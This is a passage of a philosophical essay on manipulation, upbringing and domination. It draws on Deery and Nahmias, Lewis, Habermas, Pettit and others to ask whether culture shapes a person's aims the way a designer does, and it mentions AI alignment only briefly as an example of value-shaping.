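- **Stability.** The cause predicts the effect across a wide range of changes to the background conditions. Shooting someone in the heart is a more stable cause of death than shooting him in the leg, since a nearby doctor could more easily save him from a leg wound.

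One causal relation is stronger than another if it is stronger by both criteria. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person is fully free and responsible only if the source of her act lies in her own psychology.

Ernie fails this test. Suppose that just before he acts, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was about to do. His decision would then not have led to the act. Diana would have foreseen the message and built a different zygote, so her decision is the more stable cause of what he does. Nothing in Bernie's past is as stable a cause of his act, and its source is his own decision.

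Someone from the mixed town is like Bernie. Suppose she decides to train as a nurse, as her grandmother had hoped. She might well have become a nurse even if her grandmother had hoped for a lawyer, and a different teacher or a friend's illness could have led her to another career. Her own decision predicts her career much better than anyone else's wishes do. Rousseau's tutor, by contrast, could have raised a soldier if he had wanted one, and he would have dealt with whatever distracted the boy.

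This seems to give the reply the difference it needs between culture and a designer, one that doesn't depend on intention alone. It needs some adjustment to cover aims, because Deery and Nahmias are explaining acts, and people rarely decide to have an aim. For aims, the explanation competing with the tutor's wishes would be the pupil's own reconsideration of what he has learned.

As Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Diana could not exist in a universe with physical laws like ours, because information cannot travel faster than light. Even someone who knew every law of nature could not foresee everything that will affect a distant event. They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and switch on a sign. Radiation that leaves the sun as the first domino topples can reach Earth in time to break the switch, and nobody on Earth could have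 known it was coming. Over thirty years, many more unforeseeable events could interfere. A designer who wants to ensure a specific result that far ahead would have to stay and make corrections, so tracking is more relevant to real upbringings than Diana's foresight is.

### Dead, lucky and idle manipulators

To test whether tracking makes a person's aims less her own, De Marco and Cyr suggest imagining that the manipulators die as soon as they finish. If the psychologists who rewired Sally die before she wakes, they can't monitor her, but she seems no more responsible than if they had lived. A defender of Yaffe can answer that sufficiently skilled manipulators do their tracking in advance, when they plan for everything that might go wrong.

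Ordinary designers can't plan that well, but Garnett points out that they can make a person's attitudes rigid instead. Raimondi gives the example of a brother and sister in a dictatorship who receive a pamphlet exposing the leader's lies. The brother skims it and throws it away because he believes anyone who criticises the leader must be lying or stupid. His sister reads every word and takes the leader's abuses of power as proof of his strength. Both have learned to explain away any reason to think differently, so they will go on correcting themselves even if the designer dies.

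Lucky manipulators are harder for Deery and Nahmias's account to handle. De Marco and Cyr imagine a novice neurosurgeon who tries to turn sweet Nelida into a killer. By pure luck he succeeds, and she murders her neighbour Juan. His other patients die on the operating table or wake up with strange obsessions. He had no real control over Nelida, since he would have failed with her too if his aim or the day had been slightly different. The account therefore implies that the source of the murder is Nelida's own decision. But if Sally has an excuse, Nelida surely has the same one.

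In response to a similar objection about a lucky Diana, Deery and Nahmias say that if she can't control what happens, she is just another cause in the distant past and can hardly form an effective intention about what someone will do in thirty years. De Marco and Cyr think this standard is too high, because people often carry out long-term intentions without perfect foresight. The reply also misses what is special about Nelida, who lost her old values overnight. A bypassing view explains why she is excused without appeal to the surgeon's skill.

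The case of the man with the value-altering machine gives the same result. In a variation on De Marco and Cyr's story, the woman whom the machine changes by accident is the person he was driving to see. He sees on his phone that the machine has fired, so he waits. If the accident hadn't happened, he would have changed her at home an hour later, so his plan made her new character very hard to avoid. But the same signal has the same effect on her in both stories, and it is hard to believe that she owns her new values less in the one where he already planned to change her.

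These cases suggest that tracking isn't necessary for someone to lose ownership of her aims, and Frankfurt's examples suggest that it isn't sufficient. A neuroscientist who monitors a man but never has to step in still leaves him fewer possible lives, yet the man seems fully responsible for his choice. De Marco and Cyr suggest that Yaffe could deal with this by requiring, as Waller does, that the manipulator actually intervene.

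Much the same thing happens in the five-stage example. About 17 of every 100 girls would have become farmers without any correction. With the designer present, about 86 do, so roughly one in five of his successes needed no correction. If he only watches and waits, those girls have the same history as girls who became farmers with no designer, and they seem to own their aim just as much.

Tracking could do damage in the other four in five cases. A girl who comes to doubt farming and takes up something else may be using the capacity to reconsider that makes an aim her own. If the designer reverses nine in ten of her changes of mind, she still has that capacity, but it makes little difference to how she lives. How badly this affects her ownership of her aims depends on how he does it. Showing her that she has misjudged the income from fishing leaves her able to assess what he says, but intercepting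 her letters from the coast does not.

Simply making people less predictable would not help them. Garnett imagines a teacher who implants devices that generate random beliefs in his students' brains. The students largely escape his will, and many lives are open to them, but they are too irrational to live any of them well.

### When reliability and stability conflict

Tierney and Glick argue against Deery and Nahmias that reliability and stability can pick out different people. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The boss's decision is the more stable cause, because the assassin, once hired, will work through bad weather or a cold, and if she fails the boss can hire somebody else. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she chooses the method, the day and the hour. Neither decision is both more stable and more reliable, so it seems to follow that the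 murder has no causal source and that nobody is responsible for it, which is absurd.

Every repair that Tierney and Glick consider creates another problem. If doing better on either reliability or stability is enough, the boss and the assassin are both sources. But then Ernie is a source too, because his decision is as reliable as Diana's, and the account no longer distinguishes him from Bernie. Giving priority to reliability lets the boss escape blame, while giving it to stability means a pothole can be the source of a crash and excuse the distracted driver who hit it. Letting sources come in degrees doesn't solve the problem, since Ernie's decision is related to his act exactly as Bernie's is, whatever Diana did.

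Tierney and Glick conclude that we can use invariance to find where to intervene to change an outcome, which may not be where the blame lies. Filling the pothole may be the best way to prevent another crash even if the driver was at fault. So invariance is a poor guide to whether a person owns her aims, but useful for judging a social arrangement, where we may want to know what people's aims depend on and how easily anyone could change them.

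### Neighbours who correct

Yaffe's example of the robotic tutor implies that a culture could also track people, since tracking doesn't require anyone to intend the overall result. Suppose a girl in the one-tradition village stays home from the harvest festival. A neighbour notices and tells others. By the next morning several people are cool towards her, her aunt has asked whether she is ill, and the schoolteacher has praised the children who danced. The next year she goes. Gossip serves as monitoring and shaming as correction, while schooling makes departures rarer to begin with. None of the villagers has a plan for her life; at most, each wants her to come to the festival.

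Many weak corrections can add up to a strong one. Let ten villagers each have a one in five chance of bringing her back from any departure, independently of one another. All ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so together they repair about 89 percent of departures, nearly as many as the designer. In the mixed town, perhaps only two neighbours in ten would object to the same departure. With the figures from the five-stage example, this gives:

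| Who corrects her | Chance of staying on the path at each stage | Chance of reaching the end | Chance of reaching the end without one of the correctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.17 | – |
| One designer | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Ten villagers | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Two neighbours in the mixed town | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The figure for the mixed town is probably too high, because some of the other eight might encourage her to leave. Real villagers don't act independently either, and a respected elder might persuade everyone to forgive her. But the village's control can be as strong as the designer's. It is also much harder to disable, because the designer's corrections stop when he dies, whereas someone who learned the same customs takes a dead villager's place.

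Even without a manipulator, groups can produce the rigid thinking of Raimondi's siblings. Raimondi argues that this happens in echo chambers, where members trust one another and discredit outsiders, so outside criticism only strengthens their beliefs. Raimondi distinguishes echo chambers from indoctrination by how the group distributes power, since indoctrination has a manipulator at the top. That difference may well matter to whether anyone has done wrong, but the members' reasoning has the same defect in both cases.

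Deery and Nahmias would have trouble treating the village differently from the tutor, because they allow a source to be something other than an agent. Suppose the noise of a lawnmower predicts better than anything in a man's own mind that he will walk past a person in need. The noise is then the source, and he may be less responsible. A village custom could be a source too. If the custom had been different, the girl would have grown up differently, and few changes in her circumstances would have freed her from it, so on their account she may be no freer than Rousseau's pupil.

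One could resist this by looking for a designer behind the custom. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that if a surgeon implants a device in someone's brain and programs it to serve the surgeon's purposes, the device carries out those purposes by proxy. If a founder had set up the festival and the school to produce obedient girls, we could perhaps say that the villagers carry out the founder's purposes in the same way. Raimondi, however, holds that when an indoctrinator dies and nobody takes over, the beliefs and habits he instilled in his subject become "part of her culture", which she can pass on to others. Raimondi's description seems to fit better here, because the girl faces the same gossip whether or not there was ever a founder.

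People in the mixed town correct one another too. Harvey (1997), in *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community*, supports liberal education but argues that it indoctrinates students into a style of belief, and that no definition of "education" will remove this element completely. A teacher who values open discussion will correct a pupil who refuses to hear objections. Garnett's point about specificity explains why this is less confining. Teachers at what he calls Enlightened College train pupils to criticise and revise what they learn, so they can't predict what their pupils will eventually believe, whereas teachers at Indoctrination High aim at a fixed list of beliefs. Both schools track their pupils, but Enlightened College leaves its graduates many more possible lives.

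The reply therefore can't depend on the claim that nobody in a culture watches how people turn out and corrects them. That claim is roughly true of the mixed town with respect to a person's particular aims, but false of the village. If the tutor's corrections are what is wrong with his pupil's upbringing, then something is wrong with the girl's upbringing too, even though nobody planned it. A defender of the reply could accept this and defend only cultures like the mixed town. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the idea that an influence is less troubling just because no one designed it.

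The tutor can choose a different result, which no villager can do alone. If he decides halfway through that the boy should be a soldier rather than a farmer, he can use the same methods to steer him towards the army. The villagers could redirect the girl only if enough of them changed their minds at about the same time.

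## Teachers who share a standard with their pupils, and designers who do not

A tutor who can raise a boy as either a farmer or a soldier, as the tutor prefers, is choosing what the boy will value. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, thought this freedom to choose made some educators dangerous. In *The Abolition of Man*, he argued that teachers had always moulded their pupils on purpose, but towards a standard that they had not invented and had to obey themselves (Lewis, 1944). In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) looked for the safeguard instead in the child's ability to grow up and dispute what her parents wanted for her. Either idea might explain why a tutor's plan seems worse than a mother's, even though the tutor and the mother both intend a result and correct departures from it.

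### Old birds and poultry-keepers

In Lewis's example, a Roman father tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. The father believes this. He feels the emotion he is passing on and thinks a noble death deserves it. Another teacher might consider such talk empty but still want young men to feel this way, because their deaths are useful to the survivors. Lewis compares the father to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the other teacher to a poultry-keeper, who makes young birds "thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

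The two sons may feel the same thing and die in the same battle, so the difference lies in how each teacher relates to what he teaches. Lewis thinks the father's sincerity isn't enough, and that the father also answers to an objective morality, which Lewis calls the Tao, from the Chinese word for "way". On this view, some attitudes fit the world and others don't, whoever holds them. Lewis thought the great traditions had all recognized this morality, and his appendix collects Egyptian, Babylonian, Norse and Chinese sayings about duties such as honouring parents and not murdering.

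Lewis thinks people may improve the Tao, but only from within. He contrasts a great poet, who changes his native language in its own spirit, with a theorist who wants to overhaul its spelling for commercial convenience. A moral reformer may show that one precept conflicts with a more basic one. But she may not ask "Who said so?" of morality as a whole, because Lewis thinks that question would undermine every value, including the one that led her to ask it.

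Lewis fears the conditioners, an imagined elite in some future age with an all-powerful state and a working science of the mind. Earlier planners had mostly failed. John Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis is grateful that real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate enough to defeat such schemes. The conditioners would succeed, and they would also "decide what kind of conscience they will produce". Duty could not guide this decision, because they would also be deciding whether people continue to feel duty. Lewis concludes that they would have only their own impulses to guide them, and that everyone born later would live under the result.

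Lewis thought influence could do this sort of damage even when nobody planned its effects. *The Abolition of Man* opens with two schoolmasters whose English textbook treats statements of value as mere reports of feeling. Lewis doubts that they meant to teach philosophy, but their reader absorbs an assumption from the book. Ten years later, he has forgotten where he got it, and it leads him to take one side on a question he has never recognized as controversial.

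### If there is no Tao

Carlsmith takes the conditioners seriously because of AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims their makers intend. Work on alignment usually treats values as natural phenomena that engineers can understand and change, and some prominent people in the field deny that objective morality exists. If AI gave such people lasting influence over what later generations value, they would be in roughly the conditioners' position. On Carlsmith's reading, Lewis would object even if they used it to produce honest and kind people, because they would still be imposing a preference rather than responding to something with authority over everyone.

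Carlsmith's main objection is that Lewis's argument depends on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Lewis's warning that without the Tao every ruler is a tyrant may make readers hope that realism is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

If realism is false, Lewis's argument condemns far too many people. The Roman father's lesson would then rest only on what he wants, and so would the opposite lesson, that dying for one's country is foolish. He could try to teach his son only what follows from the boy's own values, but a small child hardly has any yet. Parents, teachers and friends would all be poultry-keepers, differing from the conditioners only in having less power. Carlsmith grants Lewis that people who reject realism have no obvious way to separate moral argument from conditioning, but he thinks they can still care about how an influence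 works. He is happy for people to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of their doing it by adjusting his neurons. Realists need this distinction as well, because having the true values would not entitle anyone to forcibly rewire people until they agreed.

Carlsmith also argues that Lewis neglects the difference between creating a person and altering one, and that our influence on future generations mostly determines which people will exist. This objection works well against Lewis's argument about breeding, but much less well against his argument about schooling and propaganda, which the conditioners also use and which act on children who already exist.

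Part of Lewis's idea can survive without realism, as his comparison with language suggests. People made English grammar, yet a pupil can catch her teacher in a grammatical mistake, and the teacher has to admit it. Similarly, if the Roman father runs away from a battle, or backs a war that does Rome no good, his son can use the father's own lesson against him. A poultry-keeper's chickens have no such standard to appeal to. A shared standard is valuable partly because it gives the pupil grounds for arguing with the teacher, even if people invented the standard.

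But a teacher can hold himself to a terrible standard. A fanatic who would gladly die for his cause is as sincere as the Roman father, and pupils who judge him by the standard they share with him can fault him only for not being fanatical enough.

### Upbringing that a child can answer

Habermas argued against what he called liberal eugenics, in which parents rather than the state would choose genetic improvements for their children. Its defenders point out that parents may already hire special tutors and send their children to training camps, and ask why choosing genes should be any different.

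1. Parents bring up a child by communicating with her. Their expectations are connected with reasons, even if she is too young to follow them, and she is always someone they are addressing.
2. She can therefore answer. As an adolescent she can work out how she came by an expectation, reject it and break away. Habermas thought that psychoanalysis could undo even neurotic fixations in this way.
3. Parents who choose her genes consult only their own preferences. Their expectation becomes part of her body before anyone can discuss it with her, and no later argument will remove it. Habermas called the genetic programme "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".
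4. She may be glad of what they chose, just as a child may be glad to enter the family trade. But nobody can guarantee this. If she isn't, she may feel that she shares the authorship of her life with someone else, and so find it harder to take sole responsibility for it.
5. She can never trade places with her designers. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person cannot go back and design the people who designed her. Habermas thought that people can treat one another as equals only if no such dependence is permanent.

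Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since a doctor can reasonably assume that the future person would consent to avoiding extreme suffering.

Habermas did not object to altering genes as such. When the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin varied the details of the case, Habermas agreed that his argument would not apply if the altered person could painlessly reverse the change or had chosen it herself. Keeping the change secret would prevent a conflict with her parents' intentions, but only by adding deception to the design. Dworkin also raised the case of a design that covers someone's entire identity, leaving her no separate self from which to object. Habermas answered that other people could object for her. He would presumably say the same about Copp's robot, although it is hard to identify what the robot has lost.

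### Early training, genes and chance

In practice, people find much of their upbringing very hard to revise. In *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Herissone-Kelly reports the bioethicist John Harris's point that parents and teachers settle a child's diet, schooling and values. If influence of that kind destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous. In a postscript, Habermas considered a case in which parents drill a small child in tennis or the violin before she can accept or refuse, and as an adult she wants a completely different life. He conceded that if the effects of such training are irreversible, it is open to the same criticism as a genetic design.

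Sorgner (2015), in *The Future of Education*, also holds that we should judge the two alike, but concludes that anyone who approves of improving children by education should also approve of improving them genetically. Habermas's concession supports the opposite lesson, which I think is the better one because it shows what to look for in an upbringing. It also changes his position considerably. His objection now applies to any influence that a person can't later revise, whether it comes from upbringing or design, and some ordinary childhoods include influence of that kind.

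A second common criticism is that genes don't fix a life plan. A girl whose parents gave her an athlete's body may never want to train. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, argues that several critics who accuse Habermas of genetic determinism have misread him as predicting what altered genes will do to people. Wienmeister thinks he was asking what Habermas elsewhere calls an ethical question, which concerns who we want to be rather than how to get something we already want. Here, the question would be whether people want to live in a world where one generation decides another's genetic make-up. In support, Wienmeister cites Habermas's remark that the change would take place "in the mind", however much the genes determine. It could even affect a child whose parents left her genes alone, because she could now blame them for not improving her.

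This reading deals with the charge of determinism, but Wienmeister acknowledges that it creates another problem. If the harm comes from how people understand themselves, and not from anything irreversible in their bodies, it is hard to say why genetic design is worse than education. A community might come to regard enhancement as part of a good life and expect its children to agree, in which case Habermas would have no compelling argument against it. The harm might also fade. Habermas himself wondered whether people would say "so what?" and get used to the idea.

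The claim about authorship has a further problem. As Michael Sandel argues in a passage that Herissone-Kelly quotes, nobody chooses her own genes, so a designer does not take that choice away from her. A woman with ordinary genes cannot revise them either. In one respect she is worse placed, because she has nobody to complain to, whereas Habermas notes that a designed child can demand that her parents justify what they did. The difference between them is that someone intended the designed person's genes, and the cases of Ernie and Bernie gave us little reason to think that this makes a person's aims any less her own.

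Herissone-Kelly tries to defend the idea that origins matter. Part of the point of running a four-minute mile is running it yourself, so strapping motors to your legs would defeat the purpose. He suspects that a runner who owed her ability to genetic enhancement would have much the same problem, even if she had chosen the enhancement herself. He admits that he is starting from an intuition and is unsure whether anyone can justify it. Even if the intuition is right, it concerns her talents and does not show that wanting to run would be any less her own aim.

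Habermas's claim about equality is stronger, though it too has critics. Fenton (2006), in *Liberal Eugenics and Human Nature*, observes that parents and children are already unequal, and that people have dealt with inequalities like this by recognizing universal human rights. A designed person who could still reject the way things are could address her makers as their moral equal. That seems right, and it means design would not exclude anyone from the moral community. But a person can be her parents' moral equal and still have a legitimate complaint about what they did to her.

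### What it takes to answer back

Together, these arguments give a test of whether a person can answer back to an influence. She can if she knows about it, can put her objections to someone who must either meet them or give way, and can then revise its effects on her. A shared standard helps with the second condition, because she can base her objections on something the other person also accepts.

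Habermas often says only that adolescents can answer "in principle", and almost every upbringing meets that standard. Even Raimondi's siblings, who explain away any criticism they read of their dictator, might in principle see through their schooling one day. To distinguish one upbringing from another, the test must take into account what would probably happen to someone who objected, and what she would lose by objecting.

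The mixed town does well. The girl's grandmother may not live by everything she preaches, but she usually gives a reason when the girl asks for one, and the atheist next door can supply counterarguments. The girl can also tell her grandmother she is being unfair, and sometimes her grandmother will back down.

Rival persuaders differ in whether they believe what they promote and whether people can argue with them. A missionary normally believes what he says and will argue about it at length. A cigarette company's advertising director may forbid his own children to smoke, which makes him a poultry-keeper in Lewis's sense, and people cannot argue with his billboards. Ignoring a billboard protects a person from its influence but does not make the company answer to her.

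The one-tradition village passes Lewis's test almost perfectly, since its people live by the same standards they received and hand on. Whether it passes the other test depends on how they treat objections. Suppose a young woman says that the harvest festival takes people away from the sick, whom the village also teaches them to look after. If the elders discuss this and move the festival, she has been able to answer back, and in the way Lewis approves of. If they shun her until she stops, the village fails the test, even though the elders are as sincere as before and nobody designed the custom. Habermas thought that in a complex society a culture can hold its own against others only by convincing a new generation that is able to say no. People who silence dissent are no longer trying to convince anyone, so their culture fails for the same reason as a designer who won't listen. It may even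 be harder to challenge than he is, because each neighbour can truthfully say that she has no power to change the custom.

Rousseau's tutor may believe wholeheartedly in the virtues he teaches and practise them himself, but he still fails because the boy thinks he is following his own wishes and so doesn't know there is anything to dispute. If the boy finds out at twenty, he can confront the tutor and reconsider what he learned, which puts him in a better position than someone who can't reverse the effects of their training.

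Now suppose the tutor is open about his plan. He tells the boy that he hopes the boy will farm, gives his reasons, asks what is wrong with them, and changes the plan when the boy has a good reply. This designer would pass, and he would be better than the village that shuns people. He would also be less of a designer, because the boy would help choose the result.

Inviting the boy to argue is not enough, though, and Lewis's worry about the conditioners is strongest here, because the tutor also taught the boy what counts as a good reason. He could have raised a pupil who finds all his explanations convincing, and then invited objections at no risk to himself. We can't detect this by counting how often the boy gives in, because the tutor may usually be right. Better evidence would be that the boy has sometimes won on something the tutor cared about, that he has learned from people the tutor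 did not choose, and that he can object to the tutor's goals as well as his methods. It would also help if the boy could hold the tutor to the rules of their discussions, since the tutor now listens by choice and can stop whenever he likes.

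## Dependence on another's will and dependence on society

A tutor who listens to his pupil but could stop at any time keeps all his power over her. Some philosophers think that having this power is itself wrong, however well he uses it. On their view, the pupil may have worthwhile aims and argue freely with her tutor and still have a complaint, because she does both only with his permission. Nobody has that kind of power over a whole culture, so this view could support the reply without relying on intention or correction.

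### Rousseau on things and people

Rousseau gives an early version of the view in *Emile* (1762). Everyone depends on things, because the weather and their own limited strength restrict what they can do. Rousseau holds that this dependence neither harms liberty nor causes vice, while dependence on other people causes every kind of vice and corrupts both master and slave. His remedy for adults is law that no individual is strong enough to break, since people would then depend on the law as they depend on nature.

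Rousseau's remedy for a child is to give no orders. If the child ought not to do something, the tutor makes it impossible without explaining, so that the child meets an obstacle and not somebody's wishes. Rousseau thinks people put up with the nature of things much more patiently than with another person's ill will. He says a child never rebels against "There is none left" unless the child thinks it is untrue.

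It may well be untrue in Rousseau's scheme. A young child doesn't know what is possible, so the tutor can widen or narrow the child's limits at will. Rousseau thinks the boy's belief that he is in charge strengthens this control, because there is "no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom".

Rousseau describes doing this to a spoiled boy he once looked after for a few weeks, who demanded walks whenever his tutor was busy. One day Rousseau refused, and the boy set off alone. Rousseau had arranged what happened next, with the father's agreement. Neighbours remarked loudly that the boy must be a naughty child whose family had turned him out, and other boys teased him. A stranger, who was a friend of Rousseau's, followed him, spoke to him and brought him home ashamed within half an hour, just as his father was coming downstairs. Rousseau put off their next walk until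 the following day so that the boy wouldn't suspect anything. He concludes that the boy always got his lesson "from the thing itself".

The boy was depending on a man whom he mistook for a thing, by Rousseau's own distinction. If depending on people is bad because it produces resentment and cunning, hiding the tutor solves the problem, but if it is bad because it subjects one person to another's will, hiding him makes it worse, as the remark about complete subjection implies. Rousseau could say that a small boy alone in the street would have had a fright eventually, and that he wants his pupils to outgrow his help. That is a fair defence of the lesson, but it doesn't justify the pretence.

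Rousseau also thinks unplanned influence can be harmful. He calls dependence on people the work of society, and he compares a child left unprotected from society to a sapling in the middle of a highway, which passers-by bend this way and that and soon crush. He would see the mixed town's influence as harmful in the same way.

### Raz on independence

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a related idea into his definition of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that others do not coerce or manipulate her. Coercion takes away options, while manipulation leaves them intact but distorts how she reaches decisions or forms goals.

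Raz's conditions identify different problems in the village and with the tutor. The girl in the one-tradition village may lack an adequate range of options, just as she would if a landslide had closed the only road out. Rousseau's pupil lacks independence even if his tutor leaves a dozen careers open to him. Raz could not have regarded culture in general as a threat to autonomy, because he thought it supplies most of the options worth having. A career in law, for example, is possible only in a society that has laws.

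Raz treats manipulation as a special problem, even though a landslide can do as much damage, partly because of what manipulation expresses. Coercion and manipulation usually narrow people's options or distort their thinking, so by convention they express contempt, whatever their effect in a particular case. This fits the earlier finding that intention matters to whether someone has acted wrongly. But Raz's explanation doesn't show that the pupil's aims are any less his own. His condition also gives no obvious reason to object to a tutor who could manipulate his pupil but never does, since people violate it by what they do.

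### Pettit on domination

Philip Pettit objects to an agent's power to interfere with another person's choices, even when the agent doesn't use it. He is the leading modern defender of republicanism, a tradition named after the ancient Roman republic that equates freedom with having no master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation. The agent dominates the person if it can do this more or less at will. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects her basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in her society, such as whom she associates with and what she says.

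A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases is therefore still unfree, and so is an employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions but never would. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares such people to someone walking through open doors past a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. He proposes an "eyeball test", under which people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere.

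This account applies to the hidden tutor for two reasons. First, a person can be dominated without knowing it. If she learns years later that somebody had such power over her, she discovers that she was less free than she had supposed. Second, a person doesn't become free by coming to want only what he is allowed. Pettit takes this point from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. By the same reasoning, the tutor can't make his pupil free by ensuring that the boy never wants anything the tutor would refuse.

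In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit distinguished hindrances that invade a choice from hindrances that only vitiate it. A vitiating hindrance, such as illness, poverty or ignorance, leaves a person without the capacity or resources to make the choice. An invading hindrance puts the choice under someone else's control. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates the difference with a driver who can't reach the city centre. A fuel shortage would stop her driving anywhere, whereas a roadblock is aimed at this particular journey. Pettit thinks a state should deal with both kinds of hindrance, partly because people who lack resources are easy to dominate, but he counts only invasion as making someone properly unfree.

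On this account, a diffuse culture does not dominate anyone just by shaping her. Suppose nobody in the mixed town has heard of astronomy, so the girl never thinks of becoming an astronomer. Her neighbours' ignorance vitiates that choice, but none of them could have decided whether she learned of astronomy. Pettit says much the same about a new technology that makes a worker's hard-earned skills worthless. He also argues that having to live under some state does not by itself mean that the state dominates its people, because the worldwide system of states grew out of countless independent decisions and no agent maintains it. Having to grow up in some culture seems similar.

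Even a benevolent designer dominates the person he shapes. Rousseau's tutor could later use his control over the boy's surroundings for some other purpose. His good character doesn't remove the domination, because the boy still depends on him to stay good. But Pettit defines a free society by what it offers its adult members, and every parent of a small child has some of the tutor's power. The charge of domination is therefore strongest if the tutor keeps his control as the boy grows up.

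This explains something that tracking couldn't. In the five-stage example, the girls who never needed correcting seemed to own their wish to farm as fully as anyone, but the designer still dominated them because he could have intervened whenever he wanted. Natalie's case is the opposite, since the storm overwrote her values but had no will she could be subject to. So domination is a fault in the relationship between people, and someone can be dominated even if her aims are left intact.

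### Tyranny without a tyrant

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a society which enforces its own opinions, even with nobody in charge, practises a tyranny "more formidable than many kinds of political oppression". Its penalties are usually milder than the law's, but it leaves fewer ways to escape and reaches much further into daily life. Mill also thought this pressure changes what people want. They ask what someone in their position usually does, until it no longer occurs to them to want anything that isn't customary.

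Pettit can accept the point about penalties. He says that people can dominate one another through gossip, bullying and mockery, and that law can't usefully prevent all of it. He has much more trouble with people who have lost any inclination to depart from custom. If a woman has never thought of living differently, and nobody would stop her if she tried, no one is interfering with her or poised to. Pettit could say only that custom has vitiated her choice. That seems too weak a description of what Mill feared, and Mill's fear bears directly on the issue here, where her aims come from.

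Some republicans go further than Pettit and hold that impersonal arrangements can themselves dominate people. Alex Gourevitch describes nineteenth-century American labour reformers who made this case about wage work. A worker could leave any particular employer, but because a few people owned the land and the tools, he had to work for one of them. William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Marx, for whom the market dominates capitalists as well as workers, because prices that nobody sets constrain everyone. Yang describes a similar worry about bureaucracy in *Taming the Machine*. Republicans need a large administrative state to protect people from one another, but its bureaucracy may dominate them without any agent doing so.

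In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) allow that structures dominate in a derived sense, by giving some people power over others. For example, when nineteenth-century employers customarily refused to hire women, wives became more dependent on their husbands, but it was still the husbands who dominated them. Pettit suspects that the idea of domination without a dominator rests on the view that people should take charge of every impersonal force that constrains them. He considers this view absurd because it would oblige people to police unplanned changes in their language as the Académie française does.

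The example counts against the view that every impersonal constraint is domination. But a custom of marrying girls off at fifteen is as unplanned as a shift in vowel sounds and does far more harm. A structural theorist can therefore limit the charge of domination to serious constraints that people maintain by their own conduct and could change together. Pettit now concedes much of this position. In his 2026 paper, he accepts that people can complain of an injustice that no one committed, and address the complaint to whoever can put it right, usually the state. The remaining dispute is largely over the word "domination". Either way, a defender of the reply can't answer a complaint about a culture simply by pointing out that nobody is running it.

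### Masters who could combine

Simpson accepts for the sake of argument that unused power makes people unfree, and tries to show that nobody could then be free. He imagines three masters and a slave who can resist any one of them but not two.

- In one version, a single master wants to attack and the others are too kind to join him. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change his mind.
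- In the other version, all three are kind. It would now take two changes of mind to put the slave in danger, but he still has reason to keep his masters sweet, and still only their goodwill protects him.

Simpson draws a parallel with caste violence in India, where villagers have lynched Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, for drawing water from a shared well. Suppose everyone in one such village comes to reject caste. A Dalit can now use the well without fear, but only the villagers' convictions prevent an attack. If a master's kindness can't make his slave free, the villagers' convictions can't make the Dalit free either. By the same reasoning, any group strong enough to overpower someone would dominate her, and everyone lives among such groups.

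Republicans can't easily deny that loose groups have this kind of power, because they rely on it themselves. Pettit argues that the people restrain the state, in the last resort by rising up together. Simpson argues that if citizens who have not yet organized can have the power to resist a government, they also have the power to crush any individual among them.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine against someone do not yet have the ability to act together. Two neighbours might each want to attack a woman who jogs through a park every evening, but could succeed only as a pair. They can do nothing until each knows what the other wants and they have an obvious way to proceed, and asking is risky in a healthy society. A Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century is in a different position if all the white customers know that the rest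 would back anyone who ordered him out. They can already act as a team, so they dominate him even if no one says a word. Citizens of a good democracy know that others would support them against an abusive government, but nobody expects such support for an attack on a random neighbour.

This reply deals with the jogger but is less convincing about the three masters, who could acquire the missing knowledge in one short conversation. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters, but they attribute this to the likelihood that the masters will start to dominate him and deny that the masters already do. The distinction is a fine one, because the masters would need only a brief conversation before they could attack him, and even someone who already dominated him would need a moment to decide to attack.

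A difference of degree may be enough for the reply. Pettit and Simpson both treat domination as greater when interference is easier. By that measure, a tutor who can redirect his pupil alone dominates him far more than anyone in the mixed town dominates the girl. Simpson, who was writing in Ahmedabad, a city still marked by anti-Muslim riots years earlier, would answer that crowds combine very easily. That is a strong point about violence, which a few people can organize in minutes, but a weaker one about shaping aims. Making a child want to be a farmer takes years of consistent pressure, which is hard to organize without a single planner or a settled custom.

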